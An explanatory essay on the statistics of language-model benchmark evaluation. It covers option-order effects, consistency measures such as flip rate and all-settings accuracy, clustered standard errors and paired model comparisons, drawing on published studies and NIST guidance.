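An evaluator can't tell from a trait score alone that a model's answers depend on the order of the options, because any score from 0% to 100% could reflect the model's actual values. On a test with correct answers, the same problem may lower accuracy, which would let the evaluator notice that something is wrong.

Suppose a test has 100 scenarios, each with a cautious option and a bold one, and the trait score is the share of bold answers. One model always picks option A. Another picks the bold option in 50 scenarios and the cautious one in the other 50, regardless of the order of the options.

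| | Always picks A | Chooses by content |
|---|---|---|
| Score with the bold option always at A | 100% | 50% |
| Score with the bold option always at B | 0% | 50% |
| Score with the bold option at A in half the scenarios | 50% | 50% |
| Flip rate when the options swap places | 100% | 0% |

An evaluator who used only one order could describe the first model as reckless or as timid, depending on which order it was. Balancing the positions gives it the same moderate score as a model with steady views, and only the flip rate distinguishes the two. Real models have behaved like this. In *A Study on Large Language Models' Limitations in Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (2024), 13 models seemed to favour the answer "yes", but shuffling the options showed that 11 of them were picking the letter A.

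The same reasoning covers milder cases. Let s be the share of scenarios in which a model picks the bold option in either position, u the share in which it picks whichever option comes first, and v the share in which it picks whichever comes second. Then

score with the bold option first = s + u

score with the bold option second = s + v

flip rate = u + v.

Averaging the results from the two orders gives s + (u + v)/2. This removes any advantage the bold option gets from its position, but it still counts as bold half of the answers that flip when the order is reversed.

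### Surveys of older models

Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, put 25 questions from a US Census Bureau survey to 43 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4. Every model showed a substantial preference for the letter A. The paper corrects for this by averaging each option's probability over many orderings of the options. After this correction, the base models spread their answers almost evenly over the options, whatever the question. People's answers are often lopsided. For instance, most say no when asked whether they gave birth in the past year. The answers of models with further training varied more between questions but stayed closer to an even split than to the census. GPT-4 came nearest to the census, but its answers were closer to the census than to an even split on only 6 of the 25 questions.

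These corrected answers would average out evenly whether a model picked at random or always picked A, although researchers often describe them as close to random. Most of the questions were also about personal facts, such as sex, income and health insurance. A language model has none of these, so its lack of a steady answer is weak evidence about its opinions.

Earlier researchers had compared models' answers to opinion surveys with those of different groups of people, and concluded that base models best represented people with lower incomes, moderates, and Protestants or Catholics. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that these groups' own answers were the closest to an even split among the options. A model that spreads its answers almost evenly will resemble such groups whether or not it shares any of their views.

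Survey researchers know how certain changes in wording affect people's answers, so evaluators can compare a model's responses to those changes with people's when no answer is correct. In *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?*, Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2023) built 2,578 question pairs from a survey of Americans. Some pairs tested five known human biases, such as the tendency to agree. Others added typing errors, which people usually ignore. None of the nine models, all from the Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 generation, matched the human pattern on all five biases, and typing errors shifted every model's answers significantly. The test measured only the average shift over all questions, so shifts in opposite directions could cancel out.

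### Forced and free answers to a political test

The Political Compass Test has 62 propositions, such as "all authority should be questioned". For each one, the respondent chooses between four degrees of agreement and disagreement, with no neutral option. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) found 12 studies that had used the test on language models. Ten of them used prompts meant to make the model pick an option.

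Röttger and colleagues left out the instruction to choose an answer. Four of their ten models then never gave a valid answer, and the most compliant model gave one for 76% of the propositions. In a sample of 100 invalid replies, 95 stressed that the model could not express an opinion and 63 argued both sides, but only six refused to answer. When the prompt forced a choice, the test placed models on a political map even though many of them took no side by default.

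The wording of the question also affected a model's position on the map. Across ten versions of the opening line, such as "What is your opinion on..." and "What is your view on...", GPT-3.5 gave contradictory answers to 23 of the 62 propositions and Mistral-7B to 14. Both models stayed in the left-libertarian quarter of the map, but their distance from the centre changed a lot. Free-form answers to the propositions also differed from the multiple-choice ones.

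*Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) defends the test as a consistent basis for comparing models, citing earlier evidence that models lean the same way on different questionnaires, but limits its conclusions to positions on this test. The defence fits Röttger and colleagues' results, in which the direction of each model's leaning was much steadier than its size.

Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, reached a more favourable conclusion from about 8,000 questions on more than 300 topics. Large models, including Llama 3 and GPT-4o, gave fairly similar answers across rewordings, translations, and question formats (multiple-choice or written). The models were at least as consistent as the study's 165 human participants. They were less consistent on controversial topics such as euthanasia than on uncontroversial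 ones such as Thanksgiving.

The two studies disagree partly because they measured consistency differently. Röttger and colleagues counted contradictory answers, whereas Moore and colleagues compared the probabilities of the options. If a model moves from 55% yes to 45% yes, its preferred answer flips, but the probabilities barely change. The human participants gave a plain yes or no, so each change of mind counted in full, which biases the comparison in the models' favor. A model that gave every question nearly even probabilities would also look very consistent. This may be one reason why base models scored as more consistent than models with further training.

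### Steady rankings in newer models

*GYROval* tested 20 models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Didenko and colleagues asked each question at least 30 times at temperature 0, and the median model repeated its answer about 99.5% of the time. The trait scores still depended heavily on the kind of scenario. Averaged over the models and both traits, the score was 57% when the model acted on a user's behalf and 80% when it judged someone else's behaviour. Each role had its own scenarios, so some of this difference may come from the scenarios' content rather than the role.

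Didenko and colleagues argue that the ranking of the models is more stable than the scores. The evidence for this is good at the extremes, where Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranked first or second in every role on both traits. It is weaker in the middle, where T-Lite, a smaller model, moved from 19th place to 4th across roles. The average correlation between the rankings in different roles was 0.65 for emancipative values and only 0.35 for secular ones. Translation changed the ranking less. Eleven models answered the same scenarios in Russian, and the rankings in the two languages correlated at 0.90 and 0.79 for the two traits.

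A steady ranking could, however, partly reflect a steady preference for the option in one position. Didenko and colleagues kept the options in a fixed order, and the option that counted towards the trait came second in 129 of the 141 scenarios where they could identify it automatically. Suppose two models each pick that option for its content in 60% of scenarios and choose by position in another 10%. The model that favours the second position would score 60 + 0.915 × 10, or about 69%, while the one that favours the first would score about 61%. This preference would add the same kind of error in every role and language, making the ranking look more stable.

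A pilot study found no substantial order effect, but the records of its size and which models it tested are missing. The order of the options cannot fully explain the scores, since each model's scores also varied with the topic. The second option was usually a little longer and more hedged than the first. Swapping the options would measure the effect of order but would not remove this difference.

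### Statistical and practical significance

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* asked eight recent models what a state should do in 9,514 prompts about nuclear policy. It ran each prompt five times per model and shuffled the options each time. The models' choices were far from evenly split. On whether a state should pursue nuclear weapons, every model chose not to in about 99% or more of its answers. The near-even answers of the 2023 base models are therefore a poor guide to how current systems answer questions like these.

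The benchmark also shows why a statistically clear order effect can be too small to matter. In questions about crises, Claude Sonnet 4.5 picked the first of five options 22.1% of the time instead of 20%. Over 29,580 answers, chance alone would make this share vary with a standard deviation of

√(0.2 × 0.8/29,580) = 0.23 percentage points.

The excess of 2.1 points is nine times the standard deviation, so chance is not a plausible explanation. With 300 answers, the standard deviation would be 2.3 points, and chance could plausibly explain the same excess.

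Suppose Claude took the first option blindly in a share w of its answers and ignored position in the rest. Then 0.2 + 0.8w = 0.221, so w is about 2.6%. Because the order was random, those answers would be spread evenly over the five options, adding about half a percentage point to each. The eight models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in between 8% and 23% of their answers, so an error of this size would hardly affect the comparison.

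Even this estimate is probably too high. If Claude had chosen without regard to content that often, it would have recommended using nuclear weapons about 155 times, but it never did. Position probably decided the choice only when the options were already close.

Order mattered much more in the questions about arms control, which had two options, to cooperate with an agreement or not. Llama 4 Maverick picked the second option 65.3% of the time, and GPT-5.2 did so 61.8% of the time. Let c_1 be a model's cooperation rate when cooperation comes first and c_2 its rate when cooperation comes second. With each order used about equally often,

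share of answers on the second option = [c_2 + (1 − c_1)]/2.

For Llama, c_2 and c_1 therefore differ by about 31 points. Its average cooperation rate was 52%, so it would have scored roughly 68% if cooperation had always come second and 37% if it had always come first. The most and least cooperative of the eight models were also about 31 points apart, at 59% and 28%. The researchers conclude that position is not a major cause for concern. That is reasonable for their averages, because the shuffling balanced the positions, but a single fixed order could have moved Llama across most of the range between those two models.

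The averages also don't show how often individual recommendations changed between runs. All five runs agreed on only 43% of the crisis prompts. On 24%, the same model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. DeepSeek-V3.2 chose a nuclear option in 20% of its answers, but 78% of those answers came from prompts where it chose a non-nuclear option in other runs. Its high rate therefore reflects unstable answers more than a steady preference for nuclear threats. The runs differed in both option order and random sampling, so the figures don't show how much each contributed to the changes.

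### What free text and behaviour add

A forced choice shows which option a model picks when it has to pick one, which may be all that a developer needs if the finished system will choose from a similar list. It also makes controlled comparisons easy. When the researchers changed only the country that the model was advising, the average rate at which models chose nuclear options ranged from 10% for the United States to 31% for North Korea. The models therefore treat the two countries differently, but the benchmark cannot show whether this is a bias, because countries have different nuclear doctrines.

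A forced choice cannot show whether the model would have proposed any of the options itself. The researchers repeated 17 of the prompts with "None of the above" added, and the models chose it in 40 of 136 answers. On arms control they chose it in 14 of 24 answers, and all 14 proposed cooperating under certain conditions. Neither of the original two options allowed for that answer, which may also help explain why the position of the options had such a strong effect on that topic.

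Free-text answers can include such conditions, refusals and arguments for both sides, but someone has to classify the answers. Two experts matched the 40 alternative proposals to the closest listed option, or to none, and agreed on 75% of them. Some of the differences between forced and free answers may therefore come from the classification.

Didenko and colleagues also review studies that compared questionnaires with other evidence. In one study of 56 models and 29 psychological questionnaires, models that agreed more with statements describing a trait also tended to agree more with statements describing its opposite. The correlations ranged from +0.61 to +0.81, compared with −0.69 to −0.82 for people. Many of these trait scores therefore measured a general tendency to agree, which is a form of response bias. STONIC, a 2026 project, compared the values models expressed in a questionnaire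 with those in their free-text responses to situations, and found a median rank correlation of only 0.04.

Behavioural tests go further by giving the model something to do. In a task about donating money, the correlation between models' expressed values and their actions was below 0.3. A correlation of 0.3 would mean that expressed values accounted for about 9% of the variation in behaviour. A single task is a noisy measure, so the true relation may be stronger, but an evaluator who wants to predict how a model will act has good reason to test its actions directly.

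## What evaluators should report

When a test has an answer key, evaluators can show how much a score depends on the setting by reporting a few more figures alongside the headline accuracy. The made-up test below shows how to calculate them.

### A worked report

Suppose a model answers 400 four-option questions in all four rotations of the options, giving 1,600 answers. It answers 260 questions correctly in every rotation and picks the same wrong option every time on another 60. Its answer changes on the remaining 80, and it is right in two of the four rotations for each.

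| Figure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mean accuracy | (260 × 4 + 80 × 2)/1,600 | 75% |
| All-settings accuracy | 260/400 | 65% |
| Ever-correct accuracy | (260 + 80)/400 | 85% |
| Flip rate | 80/400 | 20% |

Mean accuracy estimates how often the model is right when the answer options are in an arbitrary rotation. Accuracy would be as low as 65% with the least favourable rotation for each question and as high as 85% with the most favourable. The flip rate is the share of questions on which the rotation changed the model's answer.

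The same counts help a user who can ask every question four times. The model gave the same answer all four times on 320 questions and was right on 260 of them, or 81%. When its answers disagreed, each one was right only half the time.

Very different models can have a mean accuracy of 75%, as the next table shows.

| Behaviour on the 400 questions | Mean | All-settings | Ever-correct | Flip rate |
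|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model above | 75% | 65% | 85% | 20% |
| Always right on 300, always the same wrong option on 100 | 75% | 75% | 75% | 0% |
| Right in three of four rotations on every question | 75% | 0% | 100% | 100% |

A complete report also gives the accuracy in each rotation, for example 76.5% in the original order and 73.0%, 74.5% and 76.0% in the others. The evaluator should also state the model version, prompt, chat template, readout, temperature, any limit on response length and the share of responses with no recognisable answer. Running the original order a second time shows how many answers change without any reordering.

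### One measure under several names

Researchers have proposed several measures of this kind, and three of them are all-settings accuracy calculated over different settings. Let c_ij = 1 if the model's answer to question i in setting j matches the key, and 0 otherwise. With N questions and m settings,

all-settings accuracy = (1/N) × sum over i of (c_i1 × c_i2 × ... × c_im).

One wrong answer makes the product for that question 0.

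Zhou and colleagues call this consistent accuracy and test the original question, a version with the options shuffled, a version with emoji as labels, and a true/false version. Goliakova, Renard and colleagues (2025), in *Metric assessment protocol in the context of answer fluctuation on MCQ tasks*, call it worst accuracy and change only the order of the options. Cocchieri and colleagues' measure, ReAcc, requires a right answer in seven formats, including one without labels, one that asks for the three wrong options, one that replaces the correct option with "none of the provided options", and an open question. Their companion measure, ReCon, counts the questions on which the model gives the same answer in all seven, right or wrong.

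Nalbandyan, Shahbazyan and Bakhturina (2025), in *SCORE*, report the mean accuracy, the lowest and highest accuracy in any setting, and a consistency rate. The consistency rate compares every pair of answers to the same question:

consistency rate = average over questions of (pairs of answers that agree)/(all pairs of answers).

Four rotations give six pairs of answers per question. In the invented test, all six pairs agree on each of the 320 stable questions. On each of the 80 changing questions, the two right answers agree with each other, and the two wrong answers may or may not. The consistency rate is therefore (320 + 80 × 2/6)/400 = 86.7% if the wrong answers always agree and (320 + 80 × 1/6)/400 = 83.3% if they never do.

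| Measure | Right answer required? | Result in the invented test |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent accuracy, worst accuracy, ReAcc | In every setting | 65% |
| ReCon | No, but all answers must match | 80% |
| SCORE accuracy range | No, it compares whole-test scores | 73.0% to 76.5% |
| SCORE consistency rate | No, it counts matching pairs | 83.3% to 86.7% |

Every measure in the table is calculated from the same four rotations. Published values cannot be compared directly because each research group chose its own settings.

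### What the extra figures add

Goliakova and colleagues tested how well measures calculated from only a few option orders predict the full flip rate, which requires running every possible order. They used ten open models with fewer than 10 billion parameters and 17 tasks. The table gives R², the share of the variation in the full flip rate that each measure accounts for.

| Orders used | Mean accuracy | Worst accuracy | Flip rate |
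|---|---|---|---|
| Original and reversed | 0.873 | 0.870 | 0.829 |
| One random pair | 0.881 | 0.831 | 0.479 |
| All rotations | 0.877 | 0.923 | 0.953 |
| As many random orders as options | 0.880 | 0.914 | 0.941 |

Mean accuracy alone explains most of the variation. Worst accuracy over all rotations reduces the unexplained part from about 12% to 8%. Some of that gain is automatic, because a question that flips between rotations also counts as a flip in the full set. With only two orders, worst accuracy predicts no better than the mean, and the flip rate from a random pair predicts much worse. The rotations are therefore a sensible minimum, at least for small models scored by their first token, the only kind this study covers.

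The *SCORE* tests show more clearly that a single accuracy can miss how much a model's score varies. Nalbandyan and colleagues ran nine open models from 2024 with ten prompts, with five random seeds at a temperature of 0.7, and with the correct answer moved to each position. On AGIEval, a set of questions from human exams, Yi-1.5 34B and Llama-3 70B look nearly equal by their best scores, 71.1% and 72.4%. But Yi's lowest score was 60.6%, compared with 68.8% for Llama, and Llama's consistency rate was 13.2 points higher.

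Consistency is worth reporting even when the accuracy range is narrow. Llama-3.1 8B's accuracy on MMLU-Pro varied by only 2.3 points over the five seeds, but its consistency rate was 54.4%, and it gave the same answer with all five seeds on 37.9% of the questions. The consistency rate is higher than the second figure because it gives partial credit for a question with four matching answers out of five.

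An accuracy range depends heavily on which settings the evaluator includes. One of the ten prompts, which told models to reply with a single letter, lowered every model's accuracy so much that Nalbandyan and colleagues left it out of their further analysis. Only some of their prompts asked for step-by-step reasoning, so part of each range reflects reasoning rather than wording. A range is hard to interpret unless the evaluator lists the settings used and any that were dropped.

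Changing only the order of the options also misses other kinds of instability. For *MCQFormatBench*, Takizawa, Sugawara and Aizawa (2025) rewrote 600 MMLU questions, for example by turning a sentence with a gap into a direct question. Mistral-7B-instruct lost 7.0 points of accuracy from this rewording and 2.8 from shuffling the options, while GPT-4 gained from both. Both models are older, and these are changes in average accuracy, which don't show how many individual answers changed.

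Some variations don't belong in such a test. Takizawa and colleagues also added sentences such as "73% of people believe that B is correct", and the accuracy of the base version of Llama-3 70B fell from 80.2% to 47.2%. These sentences give the model a reason, though a bad one, to change its answer, so the result concerns resistance to misleading suggestions. Including them in all-settings accuracy would mix two abilities.

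### How one variant can dominate a strict score

The three strongest models that Cocchieri and colleagues tested have similar mean accuracies but quite different ReAcc scores.

| Model | Mean over seven formats | ReCon | ReAcc | Accuracy with the correct option replaced by "none" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 84.4% | 62.8% | 58.0% | 64.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 82.0% | 50.7% | 45.6% | 55.2% |
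| GPT-OSS-120B | 81.7% | 61.2% | 54.1% | 63.5% |

Gemini is slightly ahead of GPT-OSS-120B on the mean but 8.5 points behind on ReAcc, which is good evidence that ReAcc adds information. All three models score lowest on the "none" format (last column), and a model cannot be right in all seven formats more often than in its worst one. GPT-OSS-120B beats Gemini by 8.3 points on that format, almost the same as its lead on ReAcc. The correct answer to a "none" question can be debatable, so the ranking by ReAcc may depend mainly on how each model treats an unusual instruction.

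Cocchieri and colleagues also hid the questions and showed only the options. On MedQA, GPT-5-mini still scored 44.1% in the standard format, but its ReAcc was 1.9%. They take the gap as a sign that strict scoring exposes shortcuts. However, GPT-5-mini got only 3.5% of the "none" items right, so its ReAcc could not have exceeded 3.5%, whatever it scored in the other formats.

Zhou and colleagues' true/false version has the opposite weakness. They asked only about the correct option, so a model that accepts every statement gets every question right. On C-Eval, a Chinese benchmark, Baichuan2-7B scored 54.3% in the original format and 88.5% in the true/false format. Evaluators who publish a strict score should therefore also publish the accuracy in each setting, so readers can see whether one setting decides the result.

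### Changing the test instead

*ABCD* (Nowak, Cadet and Chin, 2026) presents a protocol meant to reduce the instability instead of reporting it. The protocol puts the same dash in front of every option and tells the model to write out its chosen answer. An embedding model, which converts texts into lists of numbers that can be compared for meaning, then finds the option most similar to that answer. Across 13 open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, the variance in accuracy between positions of the correct answer fell about threefold, so the standard deviation fell by a factor of about 1.7. The protocol needed about 3% more computation.

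The effect was largest on a benchmark of random words, where no model should score above 25%. With lettered options, some models scored above 95%, because Nowak and colleagues had moved the correct answer to the same position in the solved examples as in the test question, and the models followed the pattern. With dashes instead of letters, several models fell close to 25%, although some stayed near 50%. Most of the real benchmarks had the same clue in their solved examples, so the threefold reduction may not carry over to prompts without it.

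A protocol like this can make a published score less arbitrary, but it still gives one accuracy figure, so a reader cannot see how many answers change. The similarity comparison is also a new readout, and it could confuse options with nearly the same wording, such as two that differ only in a number. People should check a sample of its decisions.

### Strict scores and guessing

All-settings accuracy has no single chance baseline. A model that guesses independently in each of four rotations gets all four right on (1/4)⁴, or 0.4%, of questions. A model that picks an option at random the first time and then picks the same content wherever it appears gets all four right on 25%. Ever-correct accuracy depends even more on how the model guesses.

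| Behaviour | Mean accuracy | All-settings accuracy | Ever-correct accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses afresh every time | 25% | 0.4% | 68% |
| Guesses once and keeps the option | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Always picks the letter A | 25% | 0% | 100% |

Ever-correct accuracy is the share of questions a model answers correctly in at least one rotation of the answer options. A high score is poor evidence of hidden ability, because a program that always picks A would score 100%. The correct answer to each question appears as option A in one of the rotations.

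Even the 65% in the invented test could include lucky guesses, and evaluators can't tell from the counts whether it does. If the 60 stable wrong answers were random guesses that the model kept repeating, it would also have made about 20 lucky guesses, one for every three wrong ones. It would then have known the answers to 240 questions, or 60%. If the 60 errors came instead from wrong options that consistently tempt the model, the 260 correct answers may include no lucky ones.

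All-settings accuracy also depends on how many settings the evaluator tries, so comparing one model's 65% over four rotations with another's 58% over seven formats does not show which model is better.

### Standard errors when questions repeat

Four answers to one question do not contain as much information as answers to four questions. If a model knows the capital of Peru, it will probably be right in every rotation, and the last three answers add little. The standard error, which measures how much a score would vary with a new sample of questions, should therefore treat each question as one observation. Let x_i be the model's average score on question i over all settings and A the mean of these averages. Then

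standard error = √{ [ (x_1 − A)² + ... + (x_N − A)² ] / [N(N − 1)] }.

In the invented test, x_i is 1 for 260 questions, 0 for 60 and 0.5 for 80, and A is 0.75. The squared differences add up to 260 × 0.0625 + 60 × 0.5625 + 80 × 0.0625 = 55. The standard error is √[55/(400 × 399)], or 1.9 percentage points. A 95% interval extends about two standard errors either way, from 71.4% to 78.6%. Treating the 1,600 answers as independent would give a standard error of √(0.75 × 0.25/1,600), or 1.1 points, and an interval that is too narrow.

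The error can be larger. Suppose a model scores 75% on 500 questions in four orders and never changes an answer. Counting 2,000 independent answers gives a standard error of 0.97 points. The other three orders added nothing, so the right figure is that for 500 answers, 1.94 points. More generally, with m answers per question and a correlation of ρ between answers to the same question, the correct standard error is larger than the naive one by a factor of

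√[1 + (m − 1)ρ].

With four orders the factor is at most 2, but it can be higher with larger groups of answers. *evalci* (2026), which presents software for these calculations, cites a case in which the correct standard error was more than three times the naive one. For a ratio that large, the formula requires at least ten answers per group.

This mistake seems to be common. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that typical evaluation programs report standard errors 40% to 60% too small. Its remedy is to resample whole questions with all their paraphrases, which gives much the same result as the formula above.

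Evaluators also need to decide which kind of accuracy the interval describes. AI 800-3, a statistical guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), separates two kinds. NIST's *New Report* (February 2026) explains that benchmark accuracy is a model's accuracy on the particular questions in the test, and generalized accuracy is its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. The formula above is for generalized accuracy. For benchmark accuracy, the questions are fixed, so the uncertainty comes only from variation in the answers to each question. If the changes in the invented test were random, the standard error of benchmark accuracy on those 400 questions would be about 0.65 points.

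Separating variation between questions from variation between answers to the same question can also reveal differences that the mean does not show. NIST applied a statistical model to the results of 22 language models. The language models averaged about 83% both on word problems about small tables and on judging whether arguments were logically valid. On the table problems, their answers to the same question were more consistent, but the questions differed more in difficulty. The statistical model requires more assumptions than the simple formula, but it gives narrower intervals when those assumptions hold.

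### Comparing models

Two models that answer the same questions tend to find the same ones hard, so an evaluator should compare them question by question. Let d_i be the first model's average score on question i minus the second's, and D the mean of these differences. Then

standard error of D = √{ [ (d_1 − D)² + ... + (d_N − D)² ] / [N(N − 1)] }.

Suppose model X gets 75% of 400 questions right and model Y gets 71%. Only X is right on 30 questions, only Y is right on 14, and they score the same on the rest. The difference is (30 − 14)/400, or 4 points. Its standard error is 1.65 points when calculated from the paired results, but 3.1 points when calculated from the two percentages alone. The difference is 2.4 standard errors by the paired method and 1.3 by the other, so the paired method gives much stronger evidence that X is ahead. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends publishing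 these paired differences and their standard errors.

Leaderboards usually compare more than two models, which makes chance differences more likely. Six models form 15 pairs, and a common correction divides the usual 5% threshold by the number of pairs, which leaves 0.33%. A gap of 2.4 standard errors arises by chance about 1.5% of the time, so X's lead over Y would no longer count as clear. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) applies pairing and a correction for multiple comparisons to six open models on 1,497 MMLU-Pro questions, and concludes that claims about their ranking need both.

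Evaluators should also test both models with the same settings. Nalbandyan and colleagues report that Llama-3.1 405B and Llama-3.1 70B can score 70.5% and 69.5% on MMLU-Pro, or 75% and 63%, depending on the order of the options. Each pair appears to compare one model's lowest score with the other's highest, so the gap may vary less when both models are given the same order. The larger model leads in both pairs, so the order affects the size of its lead more than the ranking.

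Evaluators can check a ranking by counting the settings in which two models swap places. In the rotation tests by Ok and colleagues, about 15% of model pairs swapped when the rotation changed. Among the models that Zhou and colleagues tested, Platypus2-13B ranked first of its size on MMLU with 57.1%. It fell to third, with 37.6%, when a question counted only if the model also answered it correctly with shuffled options and emoji labels, though the top three were within 1.4 points of each other. The ranking of the 70-billion-parameter models stayed the same. Swaps between nearly equal models are expected and matter little, so evaluators should report the paired difference along with the number of swaps.

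### Official guidance

In January 2026, NIST published a first draft of more general guidance, AI 800-2, on choosing benchmarks, running them, and analysing and reporting the results (NIST, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*). The guidance is voluntary, and NIST took comments on the draft until March 31.

*Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, followed in July and still linked to that first draft. The network's members are the European Union and nine countries, including the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan. *Best Practice* recommends choosing statistics to suit the evaluation's purpose, such as mean accuracy for typical performance and worst-case statistics for risk. It also recommends running several trials per question, reporting uncertainty, keeping full logs and comparing automated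 grading with human judgements on a sample. It warns that answers can vary even at temperature 0 and that a wrong chat template can degrade a model's performance unnoticed.

This general advice supports reporting most of the figures above, but the document does not specify which option orders to test or how many, and it does not define a worst-case statistic for multiple-choice questions.

### A checklist by purpose

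| Purpose | Main figure | Publish with it |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking models | Paired difference in mean accuracy, over the same questions and settings | Its standard error, corrected for the number of pairs; how often each pair swaps places |
| Estimating ability | Mean accuracy over the settings, with a standard error by question | All-settings accuracy, flip rate and a repeat control; options-only accuracy, or accuracy on open questions |
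| Showing that a model is reliable enough | All-settings accuracy, with the lower end of its interval | Accuracy in each setting; a list of the failures |
| Showing that a model lacks a dangerous ability | Accuracy with the most effective prompt found, with the upper end of its interval | The prompts tried; refusals; accuracy on open questions |

On yes/no tests, the competence floor belongs in every row.

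The two safety purposes need opposite measures, because a strict score is cautious only when a high score is the desirable result. Suppose a hospital requires at least 70% on the invented test. The model passes on mean accuracy, since even the lower end of its interval is 71.4%, but it fails on all-settings accuracy, at 65%. Now suppose the questions test knowledge useful for building a weapon, and a developer may release any model that scores below 70%. If the developer used all-settings accuracy, it could release this model even though the model answers three-quarters of the questions correctly in an ordinary order.

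An evaluator who tries many prompts to find the best one should choose it using different questions from those used to measure the reported accuracy. Otherwise the chosen prompt will look better than it is, because some of its advantage on the questions used to choose it is luck.

Repeating questions can also make a safety test look more conclusive than it is. If a model makes no errors on 400 independent questions, its true error rate could still be as high as about 3/400, or 0.75%, with 95% confidence. Asking each question with the answer options in four rotations does not reduce that upper bound to 3/1,600 if the model repeats its answers.

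### Cost, noise and comparability

Asking each question with four rotations of its answer options costs four times as much as asking it with one. For estimating mean accuracy, that money is better spent on new questions, which can halve the standard error for the same number of answers.

Evaluators can avoid most of the extra computation by reordering only a sample of the questions. An evaluator with 2,000 questions could ask each one once, then repeat a random 300 in the other three rotations. That takes 2,900 answers instead of 8,000 and estimates a flip rate of 20% with a standard error of 2.3 points. For open models, a first check can take even less computation. Goliakova and colleagues found that the probability a model gave to the correct answer in the original order predicted the full flip rate about as well as mean accuracy over several orders did. The International Network leaves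 open which steps evaluators with small budgets should prioritize.

Strict measures are noisier than the mean, though the difference is moderate on a test of this size. In the invented test, the standard error of the 65% is 2.4 points, compared with 1.9 for the mean. The choice of orders also adds noise. In Goliakova and colleagues' tests, worst accuracy and the flip rate varied noticeably between random sets of orders, while mean accuracy barely did. Fixed rotations avoid this variation. Ordinary changes between runs also lower a strict score. To separate this from the effect of order, the evaluator can also calculate all-settings accuracy over four repeats of the original order.

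Evaluators can publish new measures alongside the headline accuracy, which keeps new results comparable with old ones. In the invented test, the original order's 76.5% can still be compared with scores others obtained with the same prompt and readout. If evaluators also publish the model's answer to every question in every setting, other researchers can calculate whichever measure they prefer, including ones devised later.

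The extra figures add the least when a model's answers are stable and its accuracy is close to 100%. For example, if its mean accuracy over four rotations is 98%, its all-settings accuracy must lie between 92% and 98%. A full set of rotations would have added little for GPT-5 on the law school test, where shuffling the options hardly changed its answers. Running a small sample of questions with the options in two orders is enough to confirm such a result, but the evaluator should repeat the check on harder questions.
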